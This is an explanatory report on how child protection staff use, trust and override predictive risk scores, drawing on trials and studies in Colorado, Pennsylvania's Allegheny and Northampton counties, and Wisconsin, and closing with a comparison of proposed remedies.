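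The rule would also be a much bigger change than it sounds. About 35 percent of reports fell into the top two categories. When the score was unavailable, teams screened in about 48 percent of "high" reports and 34 percent of "very high" ones, compared with 46 percent of "very low" ones. At those rates, they would have to write an override for nearly six in ten of the reports the rule covered.

### A trial in which staff did respond to high scores

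*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. Seeing the score led to more foster care placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

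Both trials therefore found a benefit, although staff acted more often on high scores only in Northampton. The measures of benefit are not equivalent. Some of the fall in referrals may reflect the foster placements themselves, because a child in foster care is no longer in the home where the original concern arose. Hospital records would be a stronger test. The decisions also differed, since the Colorado teams used a brief report to choose whom to investigate, while the Northampton supervisors chose which cases to examine more closely.

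Grimon and Mills describe a third trial, by Fitzpatrick and others, of a similar tool in another agency. It found slightly shorter team discussions and some change in investigation rates, but the pandemic disrupted it and it was too small to detect effects on children. Whether workers saw a family's score also depended on the team and the day, so a family reported repeatedly was likely to have its score shown eventually.

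### The risk in a target for agreement

A manager who saw only the Colorado screening rates would probably have concluded that the tool had failed, and might have set a target to make staff follow it. Suppose an agency receives reports on 1,000 families and can investigate 300 of them. 150 families score 18 or more, and staff investigate 45 of these. A target of investigating 80 percent of the high-scoring families would raise that to 120. Staff could then investigate only 180 of the other 850 families, instead of 255. The families no longer investigated would include some with little history and a worrying new allegation, which is the kind of case staff cannot identify from the score.

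Low agreement does not show that a tool works either, because staff who ignored a useless score would produce the same figures. A better check is to follow the families staff screened out, grouped by score, and see whether fewer come to harm after the agency introduces the tool. In Colorado, that measure changed for children with a score of 20, but the screening rate did not.

These findings do not establish which override rule is best. In the Colorado trial, staff in both groups had the same freedom, and the only difference was whether they could see the score. The western county's morning and afternoon teams also worked under the same instructions. Neither county had a default for staff to override, so the studies cannot show what happens when an agency requires a written reason or a supervisor's approval for an override, or forbids staff to lower the level.

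The Colorado result may also depend on features that other agencies lack. Teams of several people discussed each report, and they knew that the score covered the family's past but not the new allegation. Supervisors still described the score correctly when Grimon and Mills spoke to them at the end of the trial. An investigator who fills in an SDM form usually has no team to discuss the score with. The SDM score also includes some of the family's present circumstances, so the investigator would be wrong to depart from it on the grounds that it covers only the family's past.

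## Whether workers trust the score, and when they should

Workers' trust in a score is well placed if they rely on it when it is more accurate than their own judgment and override it when it is not. More trust is therefore not always better. Researchers cannot distinguish well-placed trust from habit by the override rate alone, so they have also listened to workers as they use a score and asked them what they think of it.

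### What caseworkers said when they opened the score

The closest look at how workers use a score comes from Douglas County, Colorado, where Wildeman, Martin Eiermann and two colleagues analysed transcripts of 41 screening meetings covering 207 reports. The meetings took place during the trial by Fitzpatrick and others that the pandemic disrupted. Only some teams could see a score, which ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal from home within two years. Those teams were supposed to read the family's records and the new report, discuss them and reach a view before opening the score.

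When the score agreed with that view, the teams accepted it, and the researchers found no case in which anyone questioned it. But such agreement can be very weak evidence that the team is right, because the tool did not use the new report. A family with no history would usually get a low score even if the allegation was alarming, so a team that had underestimated the allegation would see the low score as confirming its view.

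Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. This was partly reasonable, because the predicted removal rate changed little across the middle of the scale. But treating these scores as neutral also led one team to misread an 8. The team could not decide about a report and took the score to match its own uncertainty. At that time, fewer than 5 percent of children with scores below 9 were expected to be removed, so an 8 meant low risk. The screen showed the percentages, but caseworkers discussed only the score.

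When caseworkers disagreed with the score, they usually blamed its reliance on old records or its lack of context. Some of these arguments were good. One team thought the score reflected allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, while the child lived part-time with a new step-parent. Other arguments were based on mistakes about the tool. Caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but the tool did not use them.

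The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another report open. After seeing a score of 20, a caseworker alerted the colleagues handling the open report and suggested merging the two. In both cases, the score led staff to reconsider information the team already had.

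The transcripts record how caseworkers reasoned but not what later happened to the children, so they can't show whether two changes of decision were too few or about right. The county had also only recently introduced the tool, and staff knew researchers were recording them.

### Confidence and use in Allegheny County

Before introducing the AFST, Allegheny County commissioned a study of the rollout and staff opinions of the tool. Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports a survey from early 2017 that 18 of the 21 call screeners answered. Nine of the 18 were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. All 18 had seen scores that seemed wrong for the family, though 13 said this happened only occasionally and three said it was rare.

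Some of the scores were wrong when the survey took place because the technical fault described earlier was still affecting them. Full confidence would have been a mistake, and half is not as poor a result as it may sound.

Hornby Zeller Associates nevertheless recommended increasing "buy-in". One suggested benchmark was that 85 percent of screeners would say they always or almost always used the tool to inform their recommendations. This benchmark measures only use, so it would count a screener who followed a faulty score as a success.

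The survey also shows why an agency should not rely on staff to rate their own understanding. Seventeen of the 18 respondents said they understood what the score predicted, and 16 said they understood the data behind it. A few years later, for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in the same office. Most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used. The county had deliberately told them little because its managers and the tool's developers feared staff would manipulate the inputs.

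Staff tried to work out for themselves how the score behaved. They bet on what a score would be before running it, and some ran it again without a particular relative to see how much that person affected it. Their guesses were often good, but they also drew false conclusions. Several believed that adding people to a report always raised the score, when adding more children lowered it. One supervisor still thought that receiving public assistance counted against a family, although the county had removed welfare records from the model in 2018.

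Guessing the score gives workers quick feedback on how the model scores families, but not on whether those scores are a good guide to harm. A screener who correctly predicts a 19 has learned how the model treats a long history without learning whether children in such families come to harm.

The interviews also showed that workers may follow a score they do not trust. Staff knew that an analytics team discussed their overrides at monthly meetings, and some said they sometimes went along with the score against their own judgment. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, then changed one from screen out to screen in as the researchers watched. The score was high, though not high enough to trigger the default.

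Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* is more favourable. It reports that screeners treat the score as additional information and that their decisions match predicted risk more closely than they did before the tool. Both accounts can be true, since decisions would also move closer to the score if staff felt watched.

### Distrust that led to altered answers

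At a child welfare agency in Wisconsin, staff who distrusted a tool often changed what they entered into it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) draws on two years of observation and 20 interviews there. One of the agency's tools, CANS, uses 104 items about a foster child's needs and strengths to recommend mental health services, a level of foster care and a payment to the foster parents. Caseworkers thought the tool overlooked trauma. They also knew a low payment could lead foster parents to give up the child, so they exaggerated the child's needs. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to do this without attracting attention.

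Some of the changes reflected what staff knew about a child. One child became severely depressed every holiday season, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. CANS covered only the past 30 days, so staff raised the scores in advance. They were probably right about what the child would need, but the record of the child's condition that month was then false.

Other staff at the same agency trusted its tools too readily. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021), an earlier article about the agency, quotes a program director who said that new recruits were "happy to trust the machine to just get through the day". Averaging trust across the staff of such an agency would hide both problems.

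Staff liked another tool, 7ei, which guides a team through seven topics, such as the child's relationships, and does not predict anything. They believed it improved children's lives and often cited a study as proof, but when the researchers asked for the study, only the program director could find it. Staff who trust a tool because of a study they haven't read may be right to trust it, but their trust won't change if the tool stops working.

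These are tools for planning care, so the findings may not apply to a hotline score. But the findings do suggest that a manager who sees few overrides should check for altered answers before concluding that staff trust the tool.

### Why trust is hard to get right

#### Little feedback

People usually learn how much to trust a source by finding out how often it was right. But when screeners close a report, they may hear about the family again only if someone else calls the hotline.

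Screeners would learn slowly even from complete feedback on individual cases. Suppose a screener closes 100 reports, and five of those families later have a child removed. The other 95 decisions will seem right. If a better screener would have had only three removals, neither screener could tell the difference from their own cases.

#### A different question

The screener has to decide whether a child may be in danger now, while the score estimates the chance of removal over two years. A member of Allegheny's quality and analytics staff told Hornby Zeller Associates that screeners understood "risk" as an imminent threat of serious harm.

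A screener can believe a score is accurate and still have good reason to close the report. An Allegheny supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old who skips school. The family's history may produce a high score, but truancy does not put the teenager in immediate danger. Some of the workers whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed were willing to consider long-term risk as well, but nobody had told them how to weigh it against immediate danger. Without that guidance, staff who are told to trust the score still don't know how to act on it.

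#### Counting a fact twice, or not at all

To combine a score with their own knowledge, workers need to know what the score already includes. Suppose a score implies a 20 percent chance of removal, or odds of one to four, and a mother's drug use doubles those odds. If the model left out the drug use, the worker should raise the odds to two to four, a chance of 33 percent. If the model already counted it, the chance is still 20 percent, and a worker who adjusts for it again will overstate the risk.

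Workers can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a risk factor because they wrongly believe the score includes it, as the Douglas County teams may have done with criminal records. If a father's convictions double the odds, a team that ignores them will treat a 33 percent chance as 20 percent.

A list of the model's variables would help workers tell whether the score already reflects a fact, but not in every case, because a model can include a fact indirectly. It may have no record of a mother's drug use but count the jail stays and neglect reports that resulted from it. A better test is whether the fact would surprise someone who had read all the family's records. After ten reports of drug-related neglect, the mother's drug use would not be surprising, but a violent new partner might be.

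#### Fear of blame

If a screener closes a report that scored 19 and the child later dies, anyone who reviews the case can see the score and who disregarded it. If the screener follows the score and the investigation finds nothing, few people will ask why it took place. A worker who fears blame therefore has a reason to follow high scores even when other evidence suggests they are wrong.

None of these studies followed workers after a child's death, so the argument rests on incentives and on what staff said they feared. Saxena and Guha note that agencies face severe criticism both when they fail to protect a child and when a child comes to harm after removal. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". Wildeman and colleagues also cite results from the wider trial, in which teams that saw scores became slightly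 more likely to investigate high-risk reports, and suggest that fear of missing a dangerous case may explain this.

There is also pressure in the other direction. Allegheny investigators, who do not see the score, complained to a supervisor about having to investigate reports that seemed trivial. The same supervisor closed a report with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. Which pressure is stronger probably varies by office, and neither depends on whether the score is right.

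### Remedies and the evidence for them

Agencies have tried or planned versions of most of the proposed remedies. But the studies of those agencies did not compare similar workers with and without a remedy, so the remedies' effects on decisions are largely unknown. The experimental evidence comes mainly from people making simulated decisions.

| Remedy | Use in child protection agencies | Findings from experiments elsewhere |
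|---|---|---|
| Tell workers what the score contains | Training in Douglas County and in Grimon and Mills's trial | Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it |
| Give feedback on past overrides | Planned in Allegheny in 2024 | Laypeople given feedback matched a commercial tool |
| Record a judgment before showing the score | Douglas County and Allegheny | Participants changed only 7 percent of predictions after advice |
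| Practise on closed cases | Allegheny's training used case scenarios | The feedback experiment is the nearest test |
| Explain individual scores | Researchers tried a prototype with screeners | Explanations often increased trust in wrong outputs |

#### Telling workers what the score contains

Douglas County gave all its screening staff three hours of training, which explained that the score used past records, ignored the new report and did not require any particular action. Some caseworkers later admitted they had not read the training materials, and others did not know which records the tool used. In Allegheny, a staff member said the point that the score ignores current allegations "needs to be said often because people forget".

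A short note beside every score might therefore work better than a longer course. In Douglas County, it could have said that the score did not include the new report or parents' criminal records. The note has to differ between tools, since the AFST does use the type of allegation.

Allegheny's fear that workers would manipulate the score is a reason to withhold the exact weights, but not to hide which kinds of records affect the score. Secrecy also did not fully prevent manipulation. One worker who believed that the type of allegation affected the score avoided entering too many allegations if they might raise it unfairly.

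#### Feedback on past overrides

Allegheny staff told Kawakami and colleagues about feedback on how often they overrode the default, but described none on whether they had been right. Some staff who commented on a score received replies that only defended it, and several stopped commenting. The county lost useful information as a result, since one supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data.

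Feedback would be better if it grouped cases. A supervisor could learn, for example, that a child was seriously injured or removed within a year in 8 of the 60 families for whom they overrode the high-risk default, compared with 15 of 60 similar families whose reports colleagues closed. Feedback should also cover decisions to follow the score, or staff will conclude that only overrides need defending. Kawakami and colleagues recommend choosing the measures with workers, who may notice when a measure rewards the wrong behaviour.

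In the experiment where feedback made laypeople as accurate as a tool, they were predicting offending. The experiment supports the idea that people can learn from outcomes, but it did not test whether professionals learn when to override a tool.

#### Recording a judgment first

Workers who record a judgment before they see the score may defend that judgment, as the Douglas County teams usually did. All the teams with access were supposed to open the score last, so the study cannot show whether seeing it earlier would have changed more of their decisions.

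Allegheny's screeners also rated risk and safety before viewing the score, and the software then locked their ratings. One screener asked the county to unlock them so that staff could adjust them later. A second field for revised ratings would let staff do this without erasing the originals, and the county could compare both with later outcomes.

When a team's judgment and the score are far apart, an agency could also require the team to name the fact most likely to explain the difference and check it. This is easier for people than admitting they were wrong, and it is similar to what happened in the two Douglas County cases where the score changed the decision.

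#### Practice on closed cases

Allegheny's first training included case scenarios. Of the 14 screeners who named the most helpful part, four chose the scenarios and five chose the explanation of how the county would apply the tool. Hornby Zeller Associates did not test whether the scenarios improved decisions.

Scenarios are more useful if they come with outcomes. A trainer could take reports that are at least two years old, remove the names and ask workers for a judgment. The trainer would then reveal the score, ask for a final decision and show what happened to the child. A worker could learn from 40 cases in a few days instead of waiting years for the outcomes. The cases need to be a representative sample, because a set made up of the tool's worst failures would teach workers to distrust it in every case.

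This exercise is limited because written files leave out much of what a screener hears on a call, and trainers can learn the outcome of a closed report only if the family later appears in some agency's records. Trainers should therefore choose cases with several sources of follow-up, such as hospital records and new reports.

#### Explaining individual scores

Allegheny workers wanted to know which people and records had produced a score. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a tool, developed with child welfare staff in Larimer County, Colorado, that shows how much each factor contributed to a score. Its designers found this display promising but left the question of how it affects decisions to future research.

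Such an explanation could help with double counting. Kawakami and colleagues describe a family whose high score seemed to come mainly from the father's records. Staff overrode the score because the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. They had to guess how much his records had raised the score, but a list of each factor's contribution would have let them check.

Explanations can also mislead, because a detailed list of factors may look more authoritative than a bare number. An agency could test whether explanations make overrides more accurate by showing them in a random half of cases. Asking staff whether they like the explanations would not measure accuracy.
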